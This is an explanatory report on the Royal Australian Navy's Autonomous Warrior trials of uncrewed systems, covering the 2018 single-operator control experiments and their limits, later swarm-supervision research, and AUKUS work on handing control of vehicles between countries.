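# Autonomous Warrior: the Royal Australian Navy's trials of uncrewed systems

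## What Autonomous Warrior is and how its trials are set up

Autonomous Warrior is a series of exercises in which the Royal Australian Navy, defence scientists, companies and allied forces try out uncrewed aircraft, boats, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles, and the equipment that controls them. The large exercises took place in 2018, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AW18, AW22, AW23 and AW24) at Jervis Bay, on the south coast of New South Wales. Australia's Defence Science and Technology organisation (DST) led AW18 with the Navy in support, and the Navy took over the lead for AW22.

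Participants work from HMAS Creswell, the naval base on the shore of Jervis Bay. The site suits missions that mix aircraft, boats and submersibles because the base has room for a control centre, an airfield is nearby, and vehicles can move from the enclosed bay to the East Australian Exercise Area out at sea. The drawback is that Defence shares the area with a local community and with national parks, both on land and in the water. The organisers of a 2004 naval seminar on training under environmental law chose Jervis Bay as their case study for that reason, calling it "a most complex location" in the proceedings (Sea Power Centre, 2023).

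Autonomy here means a vehicle's ability to carry out part of a task without step-by-step human direction. The Chief of Navy launched the Royal Australian Navy's *RAS-AI Strategy 2040* (RAS-AI stands for robotics, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence) in October 2020, and its glossary grades systems by how much they leave to a person. Under full human control, a person directs everything, usually from a distance. With a human "in the loop", the system does some things alone but cannot finish its task until a person acts. With a human "on the loop", it does everything while a person watches and can step in. At the highest level of autonomy, a person sets the limits and starts the system, then has nothing more to do. Australian Defence Magazine described a British speedboat at AW18 that could run on anything from basic remote control to fully autonomous navigation. The magazine also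 noted that most uncrewed vehicles of the time had little autonomy and needed several operators each.

Foreign participants come mainly through two partnerships, Five Eyes and AUKUS. Five Eyes is the intelligence and defence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose members share defence research through The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP). AW18 took place under TTCP, according to the official summary in SLDinfo's *Autonomous Warrior 2018* (2019). Australia, the UK and the US formed AUKUS in September 2021. It is best known for its nuclear-powered submarine plan, but its Pillar II covers other advanced technologies, including uncrewed systems.

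### From Unmanned Warrior to Maritime Big Play

Autonomous Warrior was modelled on a British exercise, Unmanned Warrior. The Royal Navy ran it off western Scotland and west Wales in October 2016 with over 50 uncrewed systems, according to the British government's announcement, *Royal Navy tests unmanned fleet of the future* (2016). None of the vehicles carried weapons. The planners combined the exercise with Joint Warrior, an existing multinational exercise, to give participants a harder setting and let the Royal Navy see how the systems might fit into operations, according to Marine Technology News' *Tomorrow's Defense*. The US Office of Naval Research listed five themes: ocean mapping, anti-submarine warfare, mine countermeasures, surveillance, and command and control.

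The British Ministry of Defence later released its post-exercise report under freedom of information law, and Drone Wars' *Unmanned Warrior* (2017) summarised it. The ministry thought the technology was more robust than people generally assumed. It also recorded that two small aircraft ditched in the sea, another failed to follow the correct procedure after losing its control link, and there were minor battery fires.

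Australia's 2018 Autonomous Warrior exercise ran from 5 to 23 November. The Australian Department of Defence (2018) put participation at up to 500 people, more than 40 companies and five countries; Australian Defence Magazine counted 450 participants from 42 organisations. The magazine also counted 38 vehicles on display at Creswell: 13 aircraft, eight ground vehicles, 14 surface vessels and three underwater vehicles. The British Army held an unrelated exercise of the same name that month, and search results still mix the two.

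In its 2020 strategy, the Navy planned to go from one exercise every two years to four events a year, starting in 2021. The pandemic disrupted this plan, and the events that followed were small. At Autonomous Warrior Genesis, held at HMAS Moreton in Brisbane, uncrewed vehicles responded to an imaginary disaster on the Brisbane River. Three companies took part, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Robots aid rescue during Navy exercise in Brisbane* (November 2020). The next event, AW Discovery, was an online conference at which 15 industry groups presented their technology (Australian Department of Defence, June 2021).

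AW22 brought the series back to Jervis Bay from 16 to 27 May 2022. On the opening day, the Australian Department of Defence (2022) said it involved about 300 people, 40 organisations, three countries and around 40 systems and technologies. Naval News' *An inside look at Autonomous Warrior 2022* (2022), published afterwards, added New Zealand as a fourth country and reported over 30 distinct systems, though its list names only 22 uncrewed types. Defence's figure is probably higher partly because its category, "systems and technologies", is wider and can include control software as well as vehicles.

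AW23 lasted two weeks, ended in early November 2023 and focused on undersea warfare. More than 300 people took part, and the US Navy sent four large and medium uncrewed ships, according to Monford (2023) in *USVDIV-1 Participates Alongside RAN in Autonomous Warrior 2023*. Monford, writing for the US 7th Fleet, calls the exercise annual, but that was true from 2022 to 2024 at most. Defence said in its 2022 announcement that nothing on this scale had happened at Creswell since 2018.

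By October 2024, the exercise, with about 30 systems at AW24, had become what the Royal Navy (2024) called a "backdrop" for Maritime Big Play, the AUKUS series of experiments with uncrewed systems at sea. EX2's *Defence tests autonomous capabilities during EX AUKUS Maritime Big Play* notes that Maritime Big Play has since largely replaced Autonomous Warrior. Australia also now has a standing unit to operate such vehicles, the Maritime Autonomous Systems Unit. Naval Today's *Australian Navy names autonomous systems unit* (2026) reports its formal naming.

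### How a company got in

AW18 had three components, and Defence ran each under separate rules. Companies showed products in the Industry Dynamic Exhibition. Scientists from the TTCP countries ran the Autonomy Strategic Challenge, nicknamed the "Wizard of Aus", which tested whether one operator could manage many vehicles. The Australian Navy and Army exercised with uncrewed equipment they already had in service.

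The Australian Department of Defence's *Industry Dynamic Exhibition at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (2018), a call for expressions of interest, is the best record of the entry conditions, though it covers only the exhibition. Defence issued it on 20 June 2018 and gave applicants two weeks to respond. Defence planned to ask shortlisted applicants for a fuller proposal, then select 10 to 15 participants and no more than 24 technologies. More than 50 expressions of interest arrived and 21 companies took part, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Autonomous Warrior 2018*.

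Defence judged each entry on its usefulness to the Australian forces, its fit with seven military tasks and 11 scenarios, its suitability for the site, and its risks. The tasks ranged from mine countermeasures to support for ground troops. The scenarios included piracy, arms smuggling, the mining of an oil terminal and civil unrest. Defence was unlikely to accept barely tested concepts or mature products that offered nothing new.

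A successful company could set up a static stand, with or without a controlled live demonstration. Live demonstrations had to be self-contained, with no Defence ship or aircraft involved, and Defence could cancel any of them on safety grounds. Companies took part at their own cost and risk. They could not keep anything about the technology confidential, since the media and the public might attend. They also had to declare hazards in advance, including any that could arise if someone switched a machine on by accident.

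Exhibitors paid their own way, as participants in comparable American events usually do, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*. Defence said emphatically that it would not use the process to evaluate technologies for purchase, or even to draw up a shortlist. But the trials were never quite as separate from procurement as the call suggested. Christopher Pyne, then defence minister, described AW18 as a chance to inform future projects, and Asia Pacific Defence Reporter listed the projects, including mine countermeasures and maritime patrol aircraft. By 2022 the link to procurement was considerably closer. Commodore Darron Kavanagh, who ran AW22, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *Navy tests autonomous technologies* (2022) that evaluating industry's proposals there could reduce the cost of later acquisitions.

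### Scenarios, safety and spectators

AW18 had three themes: protecting a fleet base, catching arms smugglers and supporting an army foot patrol. In the smuggling scenario, a suspect fishing vessel enters the bay, and uncrewed systems in the air, on the surface and underwater gather intelligence on it. During the chase, its crew throw weapons overboard. After the capture, underwater vehicles search the seabed, find the weapons and identify them down to their serial numbers, and a recovery operation follows.

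DST scientists, sailors and five companies also worked together on mine clearance and anti-submarine missions in the bay, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *High-fives for autonomy on the high seas*. In one company's mine-hunting plan for AW18, an underwater vehicle would detect mine-like objects and send their positions through the water to another vehicle, which would float like a buoy and relay them ashore.

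The organisers of AW22 first checked equipment individually, then had it work together, then put it all under one command arrangement, in stages that Kavanagh called crawl, walk and run. *Writing rules for robots* (Navy News, 2022) describes the closing scenario, in which a work boat played an intruder trying to slip into Jervis Bay. An uncrewed aircraft on patrol spotted it and cued two slow, long-endurance vessels to keep watch while a fast one went to intercept. The intruder ended up in port under escort. Navy News, the service's own newspaper, gives no detection ranges or times and doesn't say how many attempts it took, so the account shows that the sequence can work but gives little evidence of how reliably.

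The organisers of AW22 capped the control systems' data links at 20 megabits per second to imitate conditions aboard a ship, Naval News reported. AW22 also included a strike display, in which one small drone identified a target and another, launched from a ship, attacked it. The British forerunner's programme was unarmed and had no such display.

Safety rules, however, made the trial conditions easier. During the 2018 scientific trial, every vehicle stayed under the control of its own ground station, whatever the experimental software commanded, and a separate exercise-control team with dozens of military staff oversaw the trial. At AW22, a fast "uncrewed" boat carried safety personnel. Defence ran that exercise on what it called a "non-interference basis" and monitored every system to protect people and the bay. The Navy's 2020 strategy requires uncrewed systems to keep environmental risk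 low even if they sink or their hulls crack. About 60 military and civilian regulators, academics and company staff also spent two days of AW22 in workshops on how to regulate such vehicles, because existing rules mostly assume a crew whose lives need protecting.

The plan for AW18 included a media day and two VIP days, with senior officers from the Five Eyes countries and regional partners expected to attend. Defence listed "potential export customers" among the people it hoped to engage. Peter Roberts of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, had called Unmanned Warrior a "sales pitch", and the Australian guest list raises the same suspicion, at least about the exhibition. Japan sent observers to AW24.

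### Demonstration, trial and exercise

Since AW18 combined a trade exhibition, a research project and military practice, "it worked at Autonomous Warrior" can mean quite different things.

A demonstration shows whether a prototype can do what its makers built it to do, according to the rough definition in the US Prototyping Handbook, which the Defense Acquisition University reproduces. When a company's boat completed its run at Creswell, spectators learned that it could do so in conditions Defence had approved as safe, but not how often it would fail or whether a rival's boat was better.

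The National Research Council's *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004) defines a scientific trial as one that begins with a hypothesis and ends with recorded results and conclusions. The 14 principles of GUIDEx, TTCP's manual for such trials, appear in OpAnalytics' *Background for the Basic and Advanced Analytic Wargaming Courses*. They call for experiments that can isolate cause and effect, firm control of conditions, and a thorough plan for collecting and analysing data. A trial that follows these principles could show that new software lets one operator do the work of several, but the scientists would need a comparison, such as the same task done with the old software or the usual crew.

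A military exercise is a simulated wartime operation for training and evaluation. Unlike an exhibition stand, it can show whether crews can plan, communicate, and launch and recover their vehicles when several units are operating at once. But weather, orders and people all vary together, so observers cannot safely credit a good result to one piece of equipment. According to the GUIDEx principles, experiments held during collective training need extra care in their design.

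The Navy has not been consistent about whether Autonomous Warrior is a test and evaluation activity. In the 2020 strategy it wrote that the series "is not a trial nor test & evaluation activity" but a way for industry and Defence to understand each other. Two years later Defence announced that AW22 would "test and evaluate" uncrewed systems. Test and evaluation means measuring performance against a specification, but the public accounts of AW22 contain almost no measurements and read like reports of a demonstration. Classified measurements may exist.

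### What the Navy wanted from it

In 2018, Pyne said the aim was to learn how robotic systems might take people out of danger or multiply a force's effectiveness. By AW23, the Australian Department of Defence (2023) had the narrower aim of developing undersea systems that complement the Navy's submarines and ships, and turning new technology into usable equipment faster.

The fullest statement of how the trials should work is the Royal Australian Navy's *RAS-AI Campaign Plan 2025*, which Rear Admiral Peter Quinn launched at the opening of AW22. It sets out a repeating cycle in which the Navy identifies a gap in what the fleet can do, defines it, decides its priority, and then runs activities to address it. Autonomous Warrior was to be the flagship for those activities, with at least one major event a year, down from the four promised in 2020. Under the plan's rules for experiments, organisers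 should state a problem without presupposing the solution and accept that a disproved hypothesis is still a result. They should also write contracts on very different terms from those of 2018, so that a successful experiment can move quickly to the next stage.

The Navy estimated that it needed an average of four people for each uncrewed vehicle. Its plan set a short-term target of one person for four vehicles, with swarms to follow. The plan relied on shared control software, which the Navy expected to develop over four years, to let one person supervise many vehicles of different types. The British were less optimistic after Unmanned Warrior. They concluded that uncrewed vehicles were unlikely to reduce staffing soon and would instead require their navy to retrain and redistribute its existing people.

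## How one operator was given control of many vehicles in 2018

Before 2018, it usually took a team of people to control a single uncrewed vehicle remotely. This loses much of the benefit of leaving the crew ashore, especially in a large fleet, where ten vehicles need ten teams and someone to coordinate them. Scientists from the five TTCP countries worked on this problem in the Autonomy Strategic Challenge, the "Wizard of Aus" part of AW18. They built Allied IMPACT (AIM), a control system meant to let one operator supervise a dozen or more aircraft, boats and ground vehicles of different types. Commander Paul Hornsby compared this to getting "lions, tigers and bears to hunt as one species" (quoted in Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019, *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018*).

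AIM descends from an American prototype, IMPACT. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, reported that it let one person effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base. AIM, the allied version, combined 22 components from 14 organisations, and all five countries contributed. More than 100 scientists from eight laboratories worked on the final demonstration at HMAS Creswell, which followed two years of preparatory events in Britain, the United States and Sydney. Getting the components to work together is probably the challenge's best-supported achievement, because integration failures tend to be obvious in a demonstration.

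### From an intelligence report to a decision

An AIM operator picks a goal instead of steering, and software works out the details. This method is named play-calling, after the way a coach calls a play. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface for Unmanned Vehicle* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) gives the example of watching a building from the air. When an IMPACT operator calls that play, one program recommends an aircraft based on factors such as travel time and fuel. Another plots a route that avoids no-fly zones, and a third monitors progress and warns the operator if the aircraft will be late.

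Suppose an updated intelligence report about a smuggling boat arrives while an aircraft is on patrol. The report may change the operator's map, the limits on where vehicles can go and the tasks available to them, all at once. AIM alerts the operator to the report and suggests reconsidering the aircraft's task. It can also draw up a new play, and one of the experts who tried it at AW18 thought it did so faster than a person could.

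When the boat's exact location is unknown, a module called the Recommender identifies the areas where a search is most likely to find it, using the available intelligence and its own simulations of how the boat might behave. It draws on simulated annealing and evolutionary algorithms, which both improve a plan by trying many variations, and on Bayesian learning, which revises probabilities as evidence arrives. For example, suppose there is a 40% chance that the boat is in a certain cove. If an aircraft that would spot it there seven times out of ten finds nothing, the chance falls to about 17%. These numbers are illustrative, as Pongracic and colleagues give none for the Recommender and don't explain how it combines the techniques.

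AIM can show the operator why the aircraft needs a new task because it keeps a provenance record, a log of where each piece of information came from and what it affected. Steven Wark of DST and three colleagues describe this record in a paper in OZCHI's *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), a collection from an Australian workshop. The record follows PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard that describes events in terms of entities, activities and agents. Reports, assessments and tasks are entities. An activity is an action or event that creates or changes them. An agent, such as a person, a vehicle or a program, carries out the activity.

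In a simplified version of Wark's example, a program (an agent) processes the updated report (an entity). This processing (an activity) produces a new entity, the task of reassessing what the aircraft should do. The record stores the links between these items, so software can trace the task back to the report that prompted it. It can also trace the report forward to everything else the update changed, including other vehicles' tasks.

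The Narrative module turns these links into an explanation. It arranges the material as a tree, with the central point at the root and background or elaboration on the branches, and shortens the explanation by cutting branches. It decides how much to cut by estimating what the operator already knows and how busy they are. Because the operator may be dealing with several other events, AIM first sends a notification that an explanation is available. A virtual human then describes the sequence aloud while a table shows the timeline and a map highlights the places involved. After hearing the explanation, the operator can call a new play or leave the aircraft where it is.

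This kind of explanation can show that a certain report and a certain program led to the new task, but not that the program's assessment was right. If the Recommender sends the aircraft to the wrong cove, the virtual human will explain the decision just as fluently. Wark's paper describes the design but does not test it on operators. In another paper in the OZCHI collection, Mor Vered and colleagues at the University of Melbourne tested a different system. They compared people who could choose which parts of a program's reasoning to see with people who had to go through all of it in a fixed order. Those who could choose performed as well, with less workload and more trust. This is mildly encouraging for AIM, which also gives explanations on demand.

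### The trials and their results

The team ran six live trials, covering smuggling, an attack on a base and the protection of a military unit. An experienced AIM operator sat at the controls while seven experts from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States watched, commented and rated the system.

In the seven simulated trials, each an hour long, the experts took the controls themselves. The trials had four types of event and 35 tasks drawn from all three live scenarios. A DST tool could log and calculate performance during a mission and replay it soon afterwards.

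One operator managed 17 vehicles, of which six were real and 11 were simulated. The real ones were a mix of air, sea and ground vehicles.

Pongracic and colleagues report average mission completeness above 92%. Operators took an average of 100.5 seconds to respond to an intruder, with a spread (probably a standard deviation) of 28.3 seconds. They answered their commander's questions in an average of 69 seconds, with a spread of 45 seconds, and were right more than 95% of the time. These figures probably come from the simulated trials, where the team planned to collect performance data.

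The team rated the workload as acceptable, though operators dropped some lower-value tasks. The timetable may be part of the reason. Thirty-five tasks in an hour is one every 103 seconds, about as long as an average response to an intruder, so a slow response could easily run into the next task. If "completeness" means the share of tasks finished, a score above 92% leaves fewer than three undone in an average trial. That seems reasonable, provided the operator dropped the right ones.

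Situation awareness, meaning how well operators knew what their vehicles were doing and what was happening around them, was rated "high" overall. Trust varied, which the team attributed to the system's immaturity or the experts' limited understanding of it. Varied trust can be appropriate, since one of the team's criteria was "calibrated trust", which means relying on a system only as much as it deserves. The published results don't include how often AIM's recommendations were wrong, so readers can't judge whether the experts trusted it too much or too little.

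Six of the seven experts saw "great value" in the AIM concept for future operations, and six thought it could reduce staffing. All seven thought it could speed up responses to new events. One added that operators would need more practice to build proficiency and trust and to learn the system's nuances.

### How far to believe them

The biggest weakness of the published results is that they lack a baseline for comparison. A boat travelling at 30 knots covers about 1.5 kilometres in 100 seconds. Whether a 100-second response is good depends on how far away the sensors detect the boat and how long ordinary crews, each controlling one vehicle, would take to do the same job. The team published neither figure. All seven experts may be right that AIM speeds things up, but this is only their opinion, although the team had the equipment to measure it.

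The live trials show what a practised operator can do, which may be much more than a sailor could do after an ordinary training course. The ratio of one person to 17 vehicles also leaves out the people at the real vehicles' ground stations and in the exercise-control team. AIM therefore reduced the number of people deciding what the vehicles should do, but the trials did not show that a navy could do without the others. The team's closing slide nonetheless contrasts four humans running one machine with one human running more than ten.

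Simulated vehicles also make the operator's job easier, unless the simulation includes breakdowns. Suppose each real vehicle has a 5% chance of needing help in a given hour, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 17 will need help in that hour is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%. Real vehicles do break down, as the ditchings at Unmanned Warrior showed, and a single operator dealing with one still has 16 others to think about.

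The team listed violations of plans and the accuracy of weapon engagements among its measures, but gave no results for either in the 2019 slides. Violations matter because an operator can finish nearly every task and still send an aircraft somewhere dangerous. *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations* (McGuire and Monarrez, 2021), a study at the US Naval Postgraduate School, found that five of six operators violated airspace limits when managing more than one ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance aircraft.

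Seven experts are also very few. If six out of seven see great value in AIM, what share of all such experts would agree? The exact 95% confidence interval answers this by finding the proportions p that are reasonably compatible with the result. At the lower end, six or more favourable answers out of seven would occur only 2.5% of the time:

7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.42.

At the upper end, six or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

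1 − p⁷ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.996.

The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 42% to 99.6%. For the question about response times, which everyone answered the same way, the true share could still be as low as 59%.

This calculation is generous because it treats the seven experts as a random sample of the people who might use AIM, each answering independently. They had spent the trials around the same system and its developers, and may well have discussed it with each other. The interval also doesn't measure whether the experts were right. However many of them agreed that AIM would reduce staffing, a navy would still have to try it to find out.

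### What researchers have found since

Later research supports the idea that one person can supervise many vehicles, but gives little reason to think there is one safe number. The most striking result comes from a US Army training site, where in November 2021 a team funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested a swarm of small aircraft and ground robots in an urban setting. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

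The commander wore a virtual reality headset and mostly directed groups of robots, using a mission plan prepared beforehand. Software could choose robots for a task and replace aircraft whose batteries were running low. Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload continuously and classed 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload. They also write that workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, which fits the low percentage if the episodes were short. Short episodes could still matter if they came at the worst moments. The study covered only two commanders, both from the team that built the system, so it shares one of the weaknesses of the AIM trials.

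Whether one person controlled the vehicles also depends on who is counted. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), about another project in the same DARPA programme, lists five human roles: a commander who sets the mission, an operator, an engineer who looks after the health of the swarm, an officer in charge of field operations, and support staff who deploy and maintain the robots.

*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) reports a search-and-rescue experiment that made the kind of comparison AIM lacked. Each participant controlled six simulated drones, both with and without a program that suggested what to do next. Half began with the program and half without, so that practice would not favour either condition. With the advice, participants found 20% more targets and searched 26% more of the area, and their workload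 did not change significantly.

The evidence for targets is somewhat weak. Barr and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement, and got p = 0.04; a two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The evidence for area is much stronger. Participants thought they could manage about 7.5 drones with the program and 6.8 without it. Both numbers are far below 17, but these operators had to check suspected targets themselves, while an AIM operator could leave more to the software.

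Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) argue in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that looking for a universal manageable number isn't practical, because the limit depends on the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones and asked them to identify the colour of one that vanished. After a small drop in the number of drones, people tended to report a higher workload than if the number had stayed the same. After an increase of eight or more, their accuracy fell. An operator's workload may therefore depend partly on how many vehicles they had a moment ago, which a single figure like 17 doesn't account for. Hunt and colleagues tested only monitoring, though, and say that in practice software could do most of it while people assign tasks and deal with new problems.

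*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared types of alert for people monitoring ground and air vehicles. Touch-based alerts, with or without visual ones, gave people better situation awareness than visual alerts alone and did not increase their workload.

Ordinary practice is more conservative than the experiments. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-stakes operations, notes that American civil rules still bar one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. It also cites DARPA's 2019 description of normal military practice as at least one operator per aircraft. *GURU* seeks much the same arrangement as AIM, in which people set the goals and limits, authorise actions and handle exceptions, while the aircraft control themselves from moment to moment.

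IMPACT was still under development in the United States in 2022. Frost and colleagues had tested its task list with 24 people, half of them working with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one, and were redesigning it so that users could see the important details faster. They were interested in having several operators share the work, as well as in having one operator control many vehicles.

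It is less clear what happened to AIM itself, but the Royal Australian Navy's 2022 target of only four vehicles per person suggests that the navy did not think AIM was ready for the fleet.

Military trials of the idea have continued on land. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes an experiment with drone swarms involving troops from all three AUKUS countries. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported on a three-week AUKUS experiment that ended with missions to test the operators' effectiveness and the technology's limits.

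## How three countries learned to operate one another's vehicles

Four uncrewed American ships, Mariner, Ranger, Seahawk and Sea Hunter, worked with Australian uncrewed vehicles and crewed warships at AW23. Ranger may have carried people for part of the time, since Monford mentions a chief petty officer in charge "aboard" the ship. Commodore Kavanagh, who ran that exercise too, said the American ships' presence had helped the AUKUS countries make progress on "the transfer of control", in which one country's operators hand a vehicle to another's. Monford, who quotes Kavanagh, describes no actual handover, so it is hard to tell how far the navies had got.

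An operator can direct another navy's vehicle only if the owner has made this possible, both technically and legally. The technical part is common control, which means shared software and message standards that let one country's operators direct another's vehicles. Allied IMPACT had addressed a different problem in 2018, which was how one operator could supervise 17 vehicles.

### What has to work

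To control a British boat off Plymouth, an operator at Jervis Bay would need a data link, which might use a satellite or a cable for most of the distance and radio for the rest. The boat's software would also have to be able to process the operator's orders. One manufacturer's boat may use a heading and a speed, while another's may use a list of points to visit, so the two countries need a shared message format that specifies what each order contains.

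Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has worked on such a format, the Collaborative Autonomy Tasking Layer. Stockel (2023) described it as a common message set for different kinds of vehicles working together where communications are limited. A NATO standard, STANAG 4817, is broader. Brett Steadman, who chairs the team supporting the standard, told Janes that it provides a common architecture and standard interfaces at several levels of command. Allies were still developing both in March 2025, according to the UK Government's *AUKUS Maritime Innovation Challenge 2025* (2025).

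A shared format reduces the work of connecting control systems to vehicles. If three countries each have their own control system and want to direct 30 types of vehicle, they need 3 × 30 = 90 separate connections. With a shared format, they adapt each control system and each type of vehicle once, which takes 3 + 30 = 33 adaptations. A new type of vehicle requires one more adaptation instead of three new connections.

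Permission to command depends partly on computer security, since the boat must accept orders from the Australian operator and reject them from everyone else. It also depends on military authority. The British could let the Australians see what the boat's cameras see without letting them steer, or let them steer without letting them use a weapon. Even access to the data is sensitive. In June 2026 the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an argument that AUKUS needs political rules on who may see shared maritime data, as well as technical standards for collecting it.

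Finally, the two sides need a procedure for handing over the boat, because it would be dangerous for both operators, or neither, to be steering it. Typically, the outgoing operator passes on the boat's position, fuel, faults and mission. The incoming operator checks the link and accepts control, and the outgoing operator keeps watch until the boat responds correctly. If the link fails during the handover, the boat needs a preset response, such as holding its position. The two sides follow the same steps with their roles reversed to return the boat to its owner, who may need it back quickly.

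### Why it is harder under water

Seawater absorbs radio signals within a very short distance. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026) explains that light can carry a lot of data, but only over short ranges, in fairly clear water and with the transmitter and receiver lined up. Longer distances require sound, which can carry a message up to about 20 kilometres, according to *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026).

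Sound is slow. It travels through seawater at roughly 1,500 metres per second, about 200,000 times slower than radio waves travel through air. Over 20 kilometres, a message takes

20,000 m ÷ 1,500 m/s ≈ 13 seconds,

so an operator would wait about 27 seconds for the answer to a question. By comparison, a signal in an optical cable covers 16,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from Plymouth to Jervis Bay, in about 0.08 seconds. The last few kilometres under water are therefore much harder than the journey around the world.

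Sound also bounces off the surface and the seabed. In shallow water the echoes can arrive spread over more than a tenth of a second, according to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026). If a modem sends 1,000 symbols a second, the echoes of each one overlap with the next hundred. The vehicle's movement makes this worse by changing the pitch of the signal, an effect that is far stronger for sound than for radio because sound travels much more slowly. *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026) concludes that ordinary radio methods don't work under water without substantial changes.

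An operator therefore can't steer a distant submerged vehicle from moment to moment. The practical alternative is to send it a short task description and rely on its autonomy for the rest, including what to do when it loses contact. *Sea Trial Validation* describes a campaign in which vehicles detected lost links and moved to restore them.

In March 2025 the AUKUS governments offered up to US$8 million in total for better ways to control underwater vehicles. They wanted near-real-time communication between vehicles, seabed equipment and command centres. They also wanted teams of vehicles that could redistribute the work if one failed, and data that would stay secure even if a vehicle was lost. These requirements suggest what the three navies did not yet have. The winners had about a year to build a prototype and demonstrate it at a multinational exercise.

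### Autonomous Warrior 2024

The three navies rehearsed in September 2024 at REPMUS, an annual exercise in Portugal. From a command centre there, their personnel controlled uncrewed vessels in Australia, more than 10,000 miles away (Royal Navy, 2024).

AW24 followed in October and was the first Maritime Big Play exercise in Australia. Hundreds of people operated 30 "asymmetric capabilities", according to the Defence Ministers' *AUKUS Pillar II in action at Exercise Autonomous Warrior 2024* (2024). The most important result was two-way control across the Pacific. Operators in the United States controlled vehicles near Jervis Bay, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled vehicles off the US coast, according to a later summary by the Australian Department of Defence. The department did not name the vehicles or describe what the operators did with them, which could have been anything from a full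 patrol to a single change of course.

Breaking Defense's *Aussie, US test wide range of naval drone tech, C2* (2024) reports that the Royal Navy identified its main contribution as Strike Net, a system that let the British control remotely piloted American and Australian equipment, and vice versa. The Americans brought their Common Control System, hardware and software that work with several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. The US government owns the system, so the US Navy doesn't have to depend on one manufacturer's controls.

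Most of the other American equipment was vehicles and systems for communicating with them. DefenseScoop's *U.S. flaunts diverse drones, high-altitude balloons and more at AUKUS event* (2024) lists GARC, a cheap small boat that can operate alone or in formation; Sea Stalker, a small surveillance boat; and Triton, which can travel on the surface or dive. High-altitude balloons were meant to keep communications going if an enemy blocked other routes. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Partners Complete Successful Tests of Autonomous and Networked Systems* (2024) adds acoustic modems with signals that can be adjusted by software, and MUSIC, a network for connecting different uncrewed systems. Naval News' *Australia, United Kingdom, United States Tout Drone Networks At Autonomous Warrior 2024* (2024) lists another small boat, the Saronic Cutlass.

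The three countries shared data as well as control. All of them analysed data from the cameras and sensors on Bluebottle, an Australian uncrewed vessel. They also analysed data from SONIX, a British system that receives messages from sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. Sharing data is easier than sharing control because nobody has to give up command, and it may be useful more often. A navy that detects a submarine through an ally's sensor can send its own aircraft after it.

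The three countries did not yet have a single control system, although Naval News also reported a workstation labelled "AUKUS Common Control". U.S. Indo-Pacific Command described an AUKUS-wide system as future work that would combine the best parts of the countries' existing ones. In early 2026, the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year’s successes as they look ahead* (2026) still listed a common system among the year's aims. According to the UK Government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026), published that May, a new AUKUS project on underwater payloads will use measures including common control systems and shared standards to improve interoperability. AW24 probably showed that the countries could connect their separate systems well enough to exchange control of some vehicles.

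Japan was an observer, as it had been in Portugal. A senior US defence official told DefenseScoop that Japan would probably become a participant, and that this could mean connecting Japanese vehicles to the shared command arrangements.

### Excalibur and the exercises of 2025

Japan took part in Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in Australia in July 2025. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) reported that Japan worked with the AUKUS countries on using sound to send tasks to an underwater vehicle. The exercise also included Excalibur, a 12-metre uncrewed submarine that stayed in British waters throughout. The British and Australian accounts of the Excalibur test differ.

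According to the Royal Navy (2025), a control centre in Australia operated Excalibur from more than 10,000 miles away, and the test showed that the two countries could communicate with it while it was submerged. The Royal Navy called this the first demonstration of "interchangeability" with such a large underwater vehicle. Interchangeability is more demanding than interoperability because one country's people or equipment must be able to stand in for another's.

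The Australians described the test more narrowly, as a demonstration that Australia could "transfer mission control" of the British vehicle back to the UK from Jervis Bay.

These accounts are compatible, since the Australians must have had control in order to hand it back. A reader of the British account might imagine Australians directing a submarine through a mission, but the Australian account would also be true if they had held control for a few minutes and returned it without sending any orders. Neither navy has published how long the Australians had control, which orders they sent or whether Excalibur carried them out. The test is good evidence that the handover worked, but it does little to show that an Australian crew could replace a British one.

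It is also unclear how the orders reached Excalibur under water. Sound could not have carried them from Australia, so they probably went through a relay near the vehicle. If that relay needed a British ship or team to run it, controlling Excalibur from Australia depended on more local help than it might appear.

At the same exercise, an Australian patrol aircraft ran algorithms that the three countries had developed together, using data from all three countries' sonobuoys. The Australian Department of Defence wrote that the algorithms let the forces find submarines faster than human operators could alone, but it did not publish how much faster.

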